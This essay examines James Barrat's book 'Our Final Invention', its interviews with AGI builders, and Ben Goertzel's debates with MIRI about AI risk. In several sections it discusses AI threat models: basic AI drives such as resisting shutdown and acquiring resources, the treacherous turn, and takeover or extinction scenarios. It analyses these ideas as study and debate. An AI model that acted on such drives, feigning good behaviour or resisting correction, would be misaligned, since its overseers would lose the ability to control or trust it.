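# James Barrat's interviews with AGI builders in "Our Final Invention"

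## The book and the people Barrat interviewed

*Our Final Invention: Artificial Intelligence and the End of the Human Era* is a 2013 book by the American documentary filmmaker James Barrat. It is about the attempt to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do the full range of intellectual tasks a person can, and what might follow if the attempt succeeds. Barrat wrote it for readers with no technical background. He based much of it on conversations with researchers and entrepreneurs who were trying to create AGI, and with a smaller group who had spent years working out how it could go wrong. Most of the builders expected good results, but Barrat came away expecting disaster unless a good deal changed first.

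Barrat was an outsider to the field. *James Barrat on the Singularity, AI and Our Final Invention* (Danaylov, 2013) lists twenty years of films for National Geographic, the BBC, the Discovery Channel and others, on subjects such as the Gospel of Judas, Herod's tomb and cave diving in the Bahamas. He came to AI through one of these jobs. In 2000 he was working on a film for The Learning Channel about the making of *2001: A Space Odyssey*, in which the computer HAL 9000 turns on the crew of its spaceship. He recalled in Smithsonian magazine's *What Happens When Artificial Intelligence Turns On Us?* that he interviewed the inventor Ray Kurzweil, the roboticist Rodney Brooks and the novelist Arthur C. Clarke, co-creator of HAL, for that film. Machines that outthink people were a popular topic at the time. The 1999 Los Angeles Times article *Are Computers on a Pathway to Replace the Human Species?*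 covered three new books on the theme, one of them by Kurzweil.

Barrat wrote that Kurzweil and Brooks were "casually optimistic", in an account that a blog reprinted as *Our Final Invention* (2016). Clarke, at home in Sri Lanka, did not share their optimism and told Barrat, "Intelligence will win out." Until then Barrat had been an enthusiast, and *James Barrat's "Our Final Invention"* (John, 2016) quotes his phrase "drunk with AI's potential" from the book's second page. After the conversation with Clarke, he started asking AI researchers what could go wrong.

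Barrat credits this turn to the idea that humans steer the future because they are the most intelligent creatures on the planet, so anything more intelligent would steer it instead. It is hard to tell how much of the wording is Clarke's. In the Smithsonian interview, given when the book was new, Barrat presents the idea as his own. In *A conversation with James Barrat*, from 2017, Clarke "said something like this". When Barrat told the story again in 2025, in *How To Maintain Dominance Over Artificial Intelligence*, the sentences appeared in quotation marks as Clarke's. The quotation became more definite as Barrat retold the story, which is relevant to the book because it contains a lot of reported speech.

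### The ideas behind the argument

In 2013 every working AI system was narrow. *How Long Till Human-Level AI?* (Goertzel, Baum and Goertzel, 2010) gave trading systems, video games and fraud detection as examples, and contrasted them with an AGI that a person could talk to. Superintelligence, which Barrat calls ASI, goes beyond AGI and is far more capable than any human at nearly all intellectual work.

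What is supposed to carry machines from AGI to superintelligence is an intelligence explosion. The term comes from I. J. Good, a British statistician who broke German codes alongside Alan Turing in the Second World War. Barrat, in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, an excerpt from the book, quotes Good's 1965 argument, which runs as follows:

1. Call a machine ultraintelligent if it far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever.
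2. Designing machines is one of those activities.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, and its successors could do the same again.
4. Machine intelligence would then "explode" and leave human intelligence far behind.
5. So the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention people ever need to make, provided it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

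The book's title comes from the last step, and Barrat points out that most writers who quote Good leave off the proviso. The first step is a definition and the second is hard to dispute. The argument depends mostly on the fourth. Good's passage gives no figure for how much each round of redesign adds or how long it takes, and if improvements get harder to find as machines get better, the rise could be slow or level off. People still argue about this. In a November 2026 podcast episode, *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) responded to readers who doubted his forecast of superintelligence by 2030, and he found several of their objections compelling.

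The speed of an intelligence explosion determines whether anyone can correct a mistake. A hard takeoff is an explosion that takes hours to months. Bess (2020), in *Plan B for Strong AI*, describes it as the "swift and radical" route from AGI to superintelligence. In a soft takeoff, the same change takes years or decades.

Barrat opens the book with a very hard takeoff. The Busy Child, a fictional program, rewrites its own code, gaining 3 percent in intelligence with each rewrite and taking only minutes for each. In two days it is a thousand times more intelligent than any human. The arithmetic is correct, since 1.03 multiplied by itself 234 times is about 1,000, and 234 rewrites fit into two days at one every twelve minutes. But at one rewrite a week, the same gain takes four and a half years. Nearly all of the dispute about takeoff concerns the gain per rewrite and the time per rewrite,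 and Barrat's scenario simply assumes both. In a blog review also titled *Our Final Invention*, Peter (2014) called superintelligence within hours the weakest claim in the book, arguing that many people who had worked on AGI thought it too improbable to bother with and that Barrat gave them no reason to reconsider. Barrat still expected a fast takeoff in the 2017 conversation, where he predicted that development would probably pass AGI "at a thousand miles an hour".

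Barrat argues that a very capable machine could be dangerous even if nobody gave it a dangerous goal. He relies on the computer scientist Steve Omohundro, who argued that goal-seeking systems tend to seek efficiency, self-preservation, resources and creativity, whatever their goal. In passages quoted on Goodreads' *Our Final Invention Quotes*, Barrat explains that nobody has to program in these "basic AI drives", because they follow from planning. A chess-playing robot can't win games while it is switched off, so a robot that plans well enough, with winning as its only goal, will act to stay switched on. More computing power also helps it win, and so does money to buy that power. The claim covers only systems that pursue goals and can foresee obstacles, and a particular machine may fit that description only partly or not at all.

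The proposed remedy is Friendly AI, a term Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in California uses for AI designed so that its goals stay good for people as it grows more capable. This is hard because a system that can rewrite itself might also rewrite its goals. Barrat adds that the work has to be done before a superintelligent system exists. Such a system would probably resist programmers who tried to change its goals, because the change would interfere with the goals it already had. He also argues that machines would not become kind on their own, since they do not evolve in a setting that rewards empathy.

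Barrat argues that human extinction through AI is "not just possible, but likely" unless people begin preparing very carefully now. In his account, a superintelligent machine could use up what people need to live without hating them, just as farmers plough up the burrows of field mice without hating mice. By preparation he means settling how such a machine will treat humans before anyone builds it, and developing a science for understanding it. He doubted that profit and rivalry would leave time for either. The opening chapter gives no probability, so it is hard to say how much he disagreed with a cautious optimist. He also told Smithsonian that the new part of his thinking was that criminals and careless users would do serious harm with AI well before it reached human level.

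### A small field

Barrat did most of his interviewing between about 2009 and 2013, when AGI was a marginal field. In a Scientific American review also titled *Our Final Invention*, Seth Baum, a researcher on catastrophic risks, described it as a small branch of AI with its own society, journal and conference series. It had little money. Baum wrote that most AI researchers dismissed the idea of an AI takeover. *2011 AI Experts* (2011), an academic paper on the views of AGI specialists, likewise described work on human-level AI as "only a fraction of the field's efforts".

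Baum and colleagues surveyed 21 people who attended the 2009 AGI conference in Washington. According to AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey*, the median respondent gave a machine a 10 percent chance of passing the Turing test by 2020, a 50 percent chance by 2040 and a 90 percent chance by 2075. To pass the test, a computer has to pass for a human in conversation. When asked to imagine an extra $100 billion in funding, respondents moved their dates by only a few years, perhaps because they thought they lacked ideas more than money.

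Barrat ran the other survey with Ben Goertzel, who led the OpenCog project and is the most prominent builder in this story. They emailed two questions to people who had attended the 2011 conference. Mills's *AGI-11 survey* reports that 60 people answered, out of more than 200 registrations. Nearly half expected AGI before 2030, and about 85 percent thought it would be good for humankind. The second question allowed only "true" or "false", and many of the comments objected to the survey's design. The 85 percent figure comes from people who had chosen to attend an AGI conference, so it describes only the community Barrat was writing about.

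The technology was different too. The first chapter lists Cycorp, Google, Novamente, Numenta, Self-Aware Systems, Vicarious Systems and the US military's research agency DARPA as working on "cognitive architectures", designs for the parts of a mind and how they fit together. Barrat also knew about artificial neural networks, programs that learn patterns from large amounts of data. He says they are widely used in speech recognition and credit approval, expects them to play a big role in AGI, and complains that nobody understands what happens inside them. He was right to expect much of them, but deep learning, the training of large networks with many layers, had not yet taken over the field, and its rise surprised him and many others. In 2017 he recalled Goertzel speaking of the need for a technical breakthrough, and said that deep learning seemed to be it. Apart from Google, most of the organisations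 on his list did not build the systems that came to dominate AI in the following decade.

### Builders, theorists and what their words are worth

Barrat's "AI makers" are the builders, who include Goertzel, Kurzweil, Brooks and Peter Norvig of Google. The risk theorists studied the dangers of AGI without trying to build it. They are Yudkowsky and Michael Vassar of MIRI, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Barrat told Smithsonian that these two institutes were "almost alone" in working on the problem. Omohundro belongs to both groups, because he ran Self-Aware Systems, one of the companies on Barrat's list, and supplied the theory of drives on which much of Barrat's alarm depends. He is therefore an exception to any claim that the builders had never thought about the danger.

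Barrat writes on page 158 of "Our Final Invention", in a passage that John quotes, that only a minority of the AGI makers he had spoken with had read anything by MIRI, the Oxford institute or Omohundro. He gives no count, but if he is right, many builders had never weighed the arguments against them. In the Smithsonian interview, published around the same time as the book, he said that people who program AI "are aware of the safety issues" and want to help. The two statements give rather different impressions of the same people, but both can be true, since a programmer can worry about safety without reading MIRI's papers.

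The book is generally difficult to use as evidence because Barrat chose the people and the exchanges, told the story himself, and had a conclusion to argue for. But his best reporting is solid. For the chapter on Good, he drove to Blacksburg, Virginia, where Good had spent the last decades of his life, and talked to his friends. Good's former assistant, Leslie Pendleton, gave Barrat a biographical note that Good had written in 1998 and never read out in public. Good's 1965 paper had begun by saying that human survival depended on building an ultraintelligent machine early. In the note, he suspected that "survival" should be replaced by "extinction". The note is written evidence that settles that Good changed his mind, though not whether he was right to.

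Other claims in the book have less support. Peter complains that Barrat insisted Google must have an AGI project, despite Norvig's denial, mainly because Google would want AGI. The numbers in the scenarios are there to make them vivid, and one is wrong. Microscopic machines that double every minute and a half would pass 68 billion in under an hour, not the ten hours Barrat gives. John calls the whole book a "rhetorical tract" and lists many of its ominous asides.

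Baum was much warmer. He thought the interviews gave an insight into the people behind AI that was available nowhere else, and that the book was weakest on solutions, which got about half a chapter. He also disclosed that he knew Barrat, was cited in the book and advised MIRI without pay. Some of the endorsements on Macmillan's page for *Our Final Invention* come from the same circle, including those from MIRI's director at the time and Vassar, its former president. To Barrat's credit, he printed an exchange that he lost. When he suggested that a superintelligence might get bored with human concerns, Yudkowsky told him that he was projecting a human emotion onto a machine.

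So the book is decent evidence that particular builders gave particular reasons around 2010, and weak evidence of how common those reasons were.

A 2023 edition of *Our Final Invention* added what a blurb on the website Boost Insights calls an "urgent new preface". The blurb also credits the book with predicting much of the "intelligence explosion" now under way, which stretches Good's term, since people were still designing the chatbots of 2023. Barrat published a successor, *The Intelligence Explosion*, in September 2025, with chapters on generative AI, the alignment problem and Good's idea. It gives much the same warning about a different set of builders. The Kirkus Reviews review names OpenAI, Google, Meta and Microsoft as the companies whose race for AGI now worries him.

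## Ben Goertzel's case for building AGI

Ben Goertzel probably knew the arguments that AGI would lead to disaster better than most of the builders Barrat met, because he had spent years disputing them with Yudkowsky and his colleagues. He agreed that AGI could wipe out humanity but still thought people should build it soon.

In a line from the book that Goodreads reproduces, Barrat calls Goertzel "peripatetic" and says he divides his time between Hong Kong and Rockville, Maryland. According to the chronology on Goertzel's website, he earned a doctorate in mathematics in 1989, taught at universities for some years, and left in 1997 to start Webmind, which aimed to create a truly intelligent AI and sell the components along the way. Webmind closed in 2001. He founded another company, Novamente, began organising the AGI conferences a few years later, and in 2008 launched OpenCog, an open-source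 project that started from Novamente's code. By 2011 he had an apartment in Hong Kong, where he worked on a stock-prediction start-up and on using OpenCog to control game characters.

Goertzel made his case in essays and public exchanges between 2010 and 2012, when Barrat was interviewing builders. In 2010 he believed he already had a workable design and lacked only the money to carry it out. He estimated that the work would take 33 people five years and cost about $25 million in the United States, or half that in Brazil or China. He expected the result to be an "AGI toddler", though he allowed that it might take eight years. Investors who asked an AI professor for advice were likely to hear that human-level AI was centuries away, so he wanted a demonstration striking enough to change their minds, as Sputnik had done for space flight.

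In *A conversation with James Barrat*, Barrat remembered the obstacle as a missing technical breakthrough. The two accounts are consistent if the breakthrough Goertzel wanted was the demonstration. Deep learning eventually convinced investors that AGI was worth funding, but most of them funded a different design from Goertzel's.

### The design of OpenCog

Goertzel doubted that any single method would produce general intelligence, so OpenCog combines several that share a memory. The memory is a network whose nodes stand for things and ideas, such as a block or a tower, and whose links stand for relations between them. Each node and link has a truth value, which records its estimated probability and how much evidence supports that estimate, and an attention value, which determines how much processing time it gets.

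One program, Probabilistic Logic Networks, draws uncertain conclusions from what is in the network. Another writes small programs by a kind of evolution, trying out many, keeping the ones that do best and varying them. Muehlhauser and Goertzel (2012) discuss both in *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1*, where Goertzel mentions that the program learner has a built-in bias toward short programs. Luke Muehlhauser was then executive director of the Singularity Institute, which became MIRI in 2013.

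Goertzel's own example of a task was the instruction "Build me something surprising out of blocks", which a teacher gives to a robot or to a character in a virtual world. In simplified form, with invented numbers, OpenCog would handle it roughly like this:

1. The words raise the attention values of the nodes for blocks and building, and of anything that has surprised the teacher before. Some of that attention spreads along the links to related memories, and the rest of the network gets little processing time.
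2. The program learner produces short building procedures and scores them by how much the results differ from earlier structures. A large block on top of a small one scores well.
3. The inference program estimates whether this stack will fall. Suppose that 90 percent of stacks with a small base are top-heavy, that 80 percent of top-heavy stacks fall, and that 20 percent of other stacks fall. The chance of a fall is then 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2, or 74 percent. (This assumes that the size of the base matters only through top-heaviness.)
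4. The procedure loses its good score, and the program learner moves on to others. It settles on an arch.
5. The agent builds the arch, and the teacher's reaction goes into the network as evidence about what surprises people.

The third step shows why Goertzel wanted the methods to share a memory. The numbers of possible programs and possible chains of inference both grow exponentially with length, so either search would become hopelessly large on its own. He was betting that each method could steer the other away from most dead ends. Only a nearly complete system could show whether that works, and by his own estimate OpenCog was about half complete in 2012. He had already warned that 40 percent of a brain doesn't give you 40 percent of what a brain does. That is reasonable, but it also meant that poor performance from the unfinished OpenCog couldn't count as evidence against its design.

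Goertzel told Muehlhauser that even the finished program would begin as an "idiot savant childlike mind" and would have to learn about the world and people from its teachers. He relied on this teaching to make it safe as well as competent.

### The "Scary Idea"

The Singularity Institute helped pay for OpenCog's launch in 2008, and for a while Goertzel held the title of director of research at the institute. Relations cooled after its leadership changed. When he blogged about his AGI work in 2010, many of the institute's sympathisers commented that they hoped OpenCog would fail so that it would not kill everyone. He replied that October with an essay, "The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)", which IEET, an institute for the ethics of new technology, also published.

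The Scary Idea is that anyone who builds advanced AGI without a proof of its safety is highly likely to bring about the end of the human race. Goertzel complained that nobody had written the argument down clearly, so he reconstructed it himself from four premises:

1. A random mind from the space of all possible minds would almost certainly not care about people.
2. Human values are complex and fragile, so an AGI with roughly human values would soon drift away from them.
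3. A hard takeoff is fairly likely once AGI reaches a certain level, and people could do little to stop it.
4. Unless the AGI has a provably Friendly design, a hard takeoff will probably end with a system that doesn't respect people's right to exist.

Goertzel thought the conclusion followed from the premises. He found the first premise plausible but irrelevant, because nobody proposes to build a random mind. People would choose an AGI's design and first goals, then raise it. This is a good reply to the argument about random minds, but designers can still get a mind's goals wrong without choosing them at random. In *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 2* (Muehlhauser and Goertzel, 2012), Muehlhauser argued that a superhuman AGI would almost certainly pursue something other than what humans want, because what humans want is complex and they are still confused about it.

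Goertzel agreed that nobody can write human values down precisely, and concluded that an AGI should absorb them by living among people. He doubted that these values were fragile, since they have kept changing throughout history. Living among people would explain how an AGI could come to understand what people value, but not why it would care, since a con artist can understand people's values without caring about them.

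He conceded much of the third premise. He thought a hard takeoff was possible, though very unlikely before some AGI had obviously matched a highly intelligent human, and he expected progress up to that point to be fairly gradual. He and the AI researcher Richard Loosemore wrote a book chapter titled "Why an Intelligence Explosion is Probable". So he and Barrat both accepted most of Good's argument but disagreed about what an intelligence explosion would do to people.

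Goertzel said he had no strong sense of the odds on the fourth premise, and that researchers would have to learn them from experiments. He said they should build artificial toddlers, scientists' helpers and robot maids, study their ethics as well as their thinking, and develop a theory from the results. Humanity could then decide whether to go further, pause, or build an "AGI Nanny" to protect people from dangerous technology.

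This plan has a serious problem, which Bostrom called the treacherous turn. A weak AI has reason to behave well until it is strong enough to do as it likes, so its early good behaviour may be poor evidence of how it will behave later. In *Superintelligence*, an article with the same title as Bostrom's book, Goertzel (2015) replied that there is no reason to think such a turn especially likely, and that researchers could test for it in systems below human level. Such tests are possible, and it would be very informative if a system turned on its makers in one. Good behaviour would be much less informative, because the theory predicts it from a weak system anyway.

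Goertzel also did not believe that anyone could prove an AGI safe. He argued that "safety" is too vague to put into mathematics, that physicists may revise the laws a proof relies on, and that any intelligent system with limited computing power will be somewhat unpredictable. He had sketched a design, GOLEM, that might keep its original goals while rewriting itself, but it needed far too much computing power to be practical. If he is right, that is as much a reason not to build AGI at all as a reason not to wait for a proof. He preferred to build because people die every day of diseases that AGI might cure, other technologies are getting more dangerous, and he saw no chance that humanity would voluntarily stop.

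Goertzel told Muehlhauser that he would give up his work if somebody showed him by rational argument that it would "most probably" be destructive to humanity. Many of his critics would stop at a much lower probability. In 2010 Anna Salamon of the Singularity Institute presented the Scary Idea to a class that Goertzel was teaching at Rutgers University, and he challenged her to defend it. By his account, she fell back on saying that the risk was not zero and that, with so much at stake, it was better to be safe than sorry. He considered this a platitude. But many people would consider a 5 percent chance of extinction reason enough to stop, even though it is far below "most probably".

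Both men made concessions in the dialogue. Muehlhauser said nobody had yet published a clear, formal argument for the Scary Idea that satisfied him. Goertzel said his confidence in a well-raised OpenCog was mostly intuition, and that he could rationally defend only the claim that it "might turn out benevolent". He added that modern democracies require much less certainty from people who want to try something than from people who want to stop them. That is true and helps his case, but it does little to reassure people who never agreed to take the risk.

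### Can a superintelligence have a stupid goal?

Much of the dialogue concerned an imaginary superintelligence that wants to turn every molecule in the universe into an image of Mickey Mouse. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis allows for this because it holds that how intelligent a mind is puts almost no limit on what it might ultimately want. Goertzel called the goal stupid and out of harmony with the cosmos. Muehlhauser asked what "stupid" could mean, since a machine that achieved the goal efficiently would be intelligent by either man's definition. He also thought the machine would keep its goal, because giving it up would mean fewer Mickey Mouses.

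Goertzel made a better argument than his appeal to the cosmos. He argued that pursuing explicit goals takes a lot of computation, so much of what a real mind does isn't controlled by any stated goal. Its goals can therefore drift as it deals with the world, and he expected them to drift away from the Mickey Mouse goal. He proposed an "Interdependency Thesis", which holds that intelligence and goals are closely linked in practice, whatever is possible in principle. In 2015 he compared the orthogonality thesis to the observation that thermodynamics allows your head to reassemble itself into a three-headed robot chicken, but gives you no reason to worry that it will.

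Goertzel was right that a mere possibility is not much of a threat. But his own thesis is only that intelligence and goals are linked, not that the link favours people. A very intelligent machine might drop every stupid goal and adopt subtle ones in which humans play no part.

Goertzel also rejected Omohundro's basic AI drives because, he argued, they assume a population of AIs competing for resources. Muehlhauser replied that the argument needs no competition, and this seems right, since Barrat's chess robot has a reason to stay switched on even if it is the only robot in the world. Goertzel's remaining claim was that a superintelligence might not pursue goals in any sense we would recognise. He said that people who describe it as an optimiser are like a dog that describes humans in terms of eating and mating. This may be true of some distant superintelligence, but it is harder to believe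 of the first AGI if that is OpenCog. In the 2015 article Goertzel described OpenCog as "far more goal-driven than any human being", although he added that its formal goals would only guide its behaviour.

### The reply to Bostrom and the case for openness

In 2010 Goertzel named Bostrom among the thinkers who did not accept the Scary Idea. Five years later he read Bostrom's *Superintelligence* as the most careful statement of that idea so far. He agreed with Bostrom that superintelligence would probably follow human-level AGI within years, and that an AGI free to rewrite itself would probably end up with different goals from the ones it started with. He partly agreed that the new goals would have little to do with human values. He did not accept that the human race would then probably die. He suggested that the AGIs might go somewhere else and leave us alone, and that we can no more work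 out the odds than ants can predict what settlers will do to their colonies.

Goertzel's main complaint was that Bostrom kept treating "possible" outcomes as "quite likely". The complaint is reasonable, but Goertzel's own estimates had no better support. He called the odds of AGI killing everyone "not that high" and the odds of it saving people from terrorists with advanced weapons "pretty high". He acknowledged that these estimates were subjective and that he had a personal stake. AGI in 2030 would probably come in time to help him, but AGI in 2300 would not. For humanity as a whole, the difference might not matter much, unless people needed AGI's help to survive until 2300.

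Bostrom had considered a tightly controlled international project, perhaps with its scientists in isolation, as a way to develop superintelligence safely. Goertzel thought this elitist and unrealistic, and he quoted the Ethiopian writer Hruy Tsegaye, who called it "the highway to tyranny". Goertzel's alternative was OpenCog, an open-source project. Anyone can inspect and improve its code, so the project gets the technical and moral insight of many more people. He acknowledged that anyone can also copy the code and use it to build killer robots. He guessed that openness would produce several AGIs that had to cooperate, and that this would be safer than having only one, but he called the question open to debate.

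The AGI Nanny fits awkwardly with the rest of Goertzel's case. He conceded that a machine able to stop people misusing technology worldwide would be "in a sense" a kind of police state, though he hoped for a compassionate one. Muehlhauser also objected that the Nanny would probably try to improve itself, so its makers would first have to work out how to keep its goals stable. Goertzel thought they could simply build one that wasn't designed to rewrite itself radically.

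### After the language models

OpenCog never reached the level of a toddler. Goertzel's group has been rebuilding it as Hyperon. He also runs SingularityNET, which The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of Episode 3* describes as a distributed network where anyone can create, share and sell AI services. Meanwhile, large language models, which learn from huge amounts of text, became the leading approach.

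In a 2026 debate, *Ben Goertzel Wants to Build AGI Even FASTER*, the podcaster Liron Shapira reminded Goertzel that he had said in a 2007 talk that AGI was possible in ten years. Goertzel replied that the talk's title included the words "If We Really, Really Try", and that hardly anyone had tried until ChatGPT appeared. Shapira conceded the point. But the condition makes the forecast almost impossible to refute, and most of the later funding went to other designs, so nobody has tested OpenCog with comparable funding.

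After OpenAI released GPT-5 in 2025, Goertzel told Info-Tech Research Group that progress looked as one would expect in the last few years before AGI. In the debate with Shapira, he put AGI at about 2029, give or take a few years. He thinks language models would be a useful store of knowledge for an AGI but objects to making them its centre, mainly because developers train a model and then freeze it, while a brain keeps learning as it works.

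Goertzel has moved closer to Barrat's view of takeoff. In 2010 he couldn't estimate the odds of a hard takeoff, but he now expects a human-level AGI to become significantly superhuman within six to twelve months. He said it could make itself ten or a hundred times more efficient just by rewriting its own software, and that this might take only a week if it weren't cautious about changing itself. This leaves little time for the patient study of early AGIs that he proposed in 2010, so most of that work would have to happen before any system reached human level.

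His reply to the pessimists is otherwise much the same. In 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of MIRI, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Goertzel answered in his newsletter, Eurykosmotron, that Yudkowsky treats intelligence as pure mathematical optimisation and leaves out the experience and relationships that shape real minds. He told Shapira that alignment, the problem of getting an AI to want what its makers intend, is rather like bringing up children, which he had found was "not that hard". Shapira objected that a child's compassion may be largely inborn. Goertzel accepted that the capacity for it is built in, and said that an AGI's designers would have to build in something similar, which Yudkowsky thinks nobody knows how to do.

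Goertzel now worries most about the interval between AGI and superintelligence, when Trump, Xi and Putin might each control an early AGI. He would rather many groups around the world had their own AGIs. Shapira could not see how so many powerful systems would stay in balance. Goertzel answered that superintelligences would find cooperation more efficient than conflict. But AIs can cooperate with one another without caring about humans, and he admitted that a network of them could be malevolent.

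So much depends on who builds the first AGI. Goertzel said he had a reasonably rigorous mathematical argument that a compassionate AGI with the right design would probably stay compassionate as it improved itself. He had looked for a similar argument that a nasty AGI would become kind, but had not found one. Earlier in the debate, Shapira had asked whether he would speed up or slow down every AI project in the world by the same amount. Goertzel said he would speed them up, because he expected to reach AGI before the big technology companies and the Chinese government either way. If he is wrong about that, his argument is much less reassuring, because he doubts that the companies are building the kind of mind it applies to.

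## Why other builders were not alarmed

Goertzel had a detailed answer to the people who feared his work. The other builders Barrat talked to gave shorter reasons for staying calm, and their reasons were not very consistent with each other. Some thought AGI was too far off to matter, while Kurzweil thought it was close and looked forward to it.

### Too far off to worry about

Barrat told Smithsonian magazine that some experts didn't worry because they thought human-level AI was still a long way off. The best argument for this view is that early safety work could be wasted, since nobody in 2010 knew what design an AGI would have, and work on one design may be useless for another. Researchers who wait can study systems closer to an actual AGI.

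Waiting is only sensible with a fairly reliable forecast. Luckbox's *When Will Science Achieve AI* describes the guesses that prominent AI researchers gave Martin Ford for his book *Architects of Intelligence*. The average for the whole group was 2099. Only two researchers agreed to be named with their guesses, Kurzweil, who said 2029, and Brooks, who said 2200. When two famous specialists differ by 171 years, it is hard to be confident that there is plenty of time.

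Barrat sided with Kurzweil, guessing in *A conversation with James Barrat* that AGI would arrive around 2030, or possibly as early as 2025. The earlier date was wrong, since he acknowledged in May 2026 on WXXI's *The journalist who saw the AI threat coming* (2026) that nobody had created AGI yet. But Brooks's date looks much worse. The programme's host, Evan Dawson, recalled Jack Clark of Anthropic predicting that AI would do 99 percent of the company's coding by the end of 2026. Writing software is a large part of designing a better AI, so this is progress on the skill that matters most to Good's argument.

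Baum had an answer that doesn't depend on when AGI arrives. In his Scientific American review of *Our Final Invention*, he rated a major AI event as much more probable than a major asteroid impact, and pointed out that NASA takes asteroids seriously. This is a good reply to someone who thinks AGI is unlikely to arrive soon, but a weaker one to someone who thinks early safety work would achieve nothing. Barrat answered the second objection by arguing that later work may come too late.

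### Robots as allies

Brooks told Barrat in 2000 that robots with advanced AI would be allies, not threats. His view makes sense for products like the Roomba vacuum cleaner, which a company he had co-founded later made. If a robot harms its owner, customers complain, the maker fixes the fault, and the next model is safer. Engineers made cars and aircraft much safer this way.

Barrat answered partly by pointing to AI's military customers, telling Smithsonian that 56 nations were developing battlefield robots and that the most advanced AI would go into weapons. Supporters of these robots argued that they would aim better than soldiers and be less emotional. But a robot can be one army's ally while it kills people on the other side. This danger is serious, but it comes from the robots' owners, so Brooks could accept it without giving up his point.

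Barrat made a better argument in a 2013 talk that WXXI replayed. He said intelligent machines would start as our tools, but "quickly, we could become their tools". Makers can correct faults one model at a time only if they can still switch off the faulty model. So whether Brooks was right about very advanced robots depends on the drives and the speed of takeoff, and his experience with ordinary robots does little to settle either.

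### Merging with the machines

Kurzweil also thought of the machines as ours. In the blog reprint *Our Final Invention*, he tells Barrat there will be no "alien invasion of robots coming over the hill", because people will have made them. In 2026 Barrat took nearly the opposite view, telling WXXI that people who compare AI to an alien invasion "have it exactly right", because we are creating an intelligence we don't understand.

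Barrat has the stronger argument in this exchange. Making something gives you control over it only if you know how your choices affect the result. Kurzweil's remark fits a program that people write line by line much better than it fits a large neural network, whose own developers can't explain in detail how it works.

Kurzweil was optimistic mainly because he expected no clear line between people and machines. In Barrat's summary for Smithsonian, computer implants would first make our brains faster and more capable, and later we would move our minds into computers. Superintelligence would then be at least partly human, which should in theory make it safe. This plan is attractive because nobody has to write down human values and put them into a machine, since the people who merge with it would bring their values with them.

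Barrat replied that humans "aren't reliably safe" either. Nobody knows what happens to a person's ethics when their intelligence greatly increases. People also have a biological basis for aggression that machines lack, so he suggested that superintelligence could be "an aggression multiplier". This reply is strong because a merger would carry over human cruelty and ambition along with kindness, and the first people to get the implants might not be the people others would choose.

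Another problem is how little the human brain would contribute. Kurzweil told Ford that a phone becomes a million times smarter by connecting to the cloud, and that people would do the same directly from their brains. If that figure is taken literally, the brain would supply about a millionth of the combined intelligence. Barrat recalled on WXXI that Kurzweil had told him human brains were "flatlining" while AI improved exponentially. If so, the human share would keep shrinking. A small part can control a large one, but this is harder if the large part has goals of its own.

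The plan also depends on the implants being good enough before AGI arrives. Otherwise, people will face a separate machine. Kurzweil's date for AGI, 2029, leaves little time to develop the implants.

### Building safe systems in stages

Omohundro took the danger seriously, since he had worked out the theory of drives himself, but he thought engineers could manage it by what he called scaffolding. They would start with a limited AI that they could prove safe, then use each AI to help design the next one and prove it safe.

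The best thing about this plan is that people would never have to check a superintelligence unaided. Checking a proof is also usually easier than finding one, so a modest system might be able to verify a more capable one's work.

But a proof covers only what engineers thought to state. If they define "safe" badly, every later system may satisfy the definition and still do harm. Goertzel doubted that anyone could define "safe" well enough. Engineers who settled for strong evidence instead of proof would face small risks that add up over many stages. If each new system had a 99 percent chance of being as safe as the last, the chance of staying safe through fifty stages would be only about 60 percent.

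Barrat liked the idea and accepted its logic, but he worried that builders would not cooperate long enough to carry it out. He proposed a body like the International Atomic Energy Agency, with companies as partners, and a conference like the one at Asilomar in the 1970s, where biologists who had suspended their work on recombinant DNA agreed on safety rules. By 2026 he was more pessimistic. He told WXXI that MIRI had worked on the control problem for 20 years and had not "gotten anywhere", and he called for a Los Alamos project on safe AI.

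Omohundro does not seem to have become calmer either. In his endorsement of Barrat's second book, reproduced on Goodreads, he urges people to read it "for the good of humankind" but warns that it can be quite disturbing.

### What the surveys show

The survey that Barrat and Goertzel ran after the 2011 AGI conference suggests that AGI researchers were calm mainly for reasons other than thinking AGI was far off. Nearly half the respondents expected AGI before 2030 and about 85 percent expected it to be good for humankind, so many must have expected both. Mills adds that nearly 90 percent expected AGI before 2100.

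The true-or-false question of whether AGI would be "a net positive event for humankind" doesn't measure how likely respondents thought a catastrophe was. Someone who gave AGI a 60 percent chance of ending disease and poverty and a 40 percent chance of killing everyone might answer "true" because the good outcome was more likely, or "false" because the bad one was so terrible. Someone who saw no danger would also answer "true". The 85 percent who answered "true" could therefore include people who were quite frightened.

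Müller and Bostrom's *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* polled several groups of experts, including people from the 2012 AGI conference. Across all the groups, respondents put the chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome at about one in three. Most of them could still have expected AGI to turn out well, but as a group they saw reason to worry.

Barrat later remembered his polling too precisely. In *A conversation with James Barrat*, he said he had polled some AI makers several years earlier and that "the mean date was 2045", with a small number saying 2100 and fewer saying never. If he meant the 2011 survey, respondents could not have given him those years, because they chose between "before 2030", "2030–2049", "2050–2099", "after 2100" and "never". To calculate a mean, he would have had to pick a year for each range, and he could not have assigned one to "never". The middle respondent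 probably chose 2030–2049, so 2045 is possible as a rough summary of the answers.

Respondents to the 2009 conference survey also estimated the probability of a strongly negative outcome if an open-source project, the US military or a private company built the first AGI able to pass the Turing test. AI Impacts reports no consensus in their answers, so this smaller survey makes the field look less optimistic than the 85 percent figure does.

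### Barrat's explanations for the calm

Barrat also tried to explain why builders were not more worried. The book's second chapter is called "The Two-Minute Problem", though he called it "the five minute problem" when he described the idea to WXXI in 2026. He said every AI expert he heard would talk for 45 or 50 minutes, then add in the last five that the technology might get out of control and even destroy us.

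The speakers' brief mentions of the danger show that they knew about it. They may have thought it unlikely, or too speculative to fill a lecture, in which case a short mention was reasonable. But Barrat's complaint is fair if they thought there was a real chance of extinction, because almost nothing else in the talk could have been as important.

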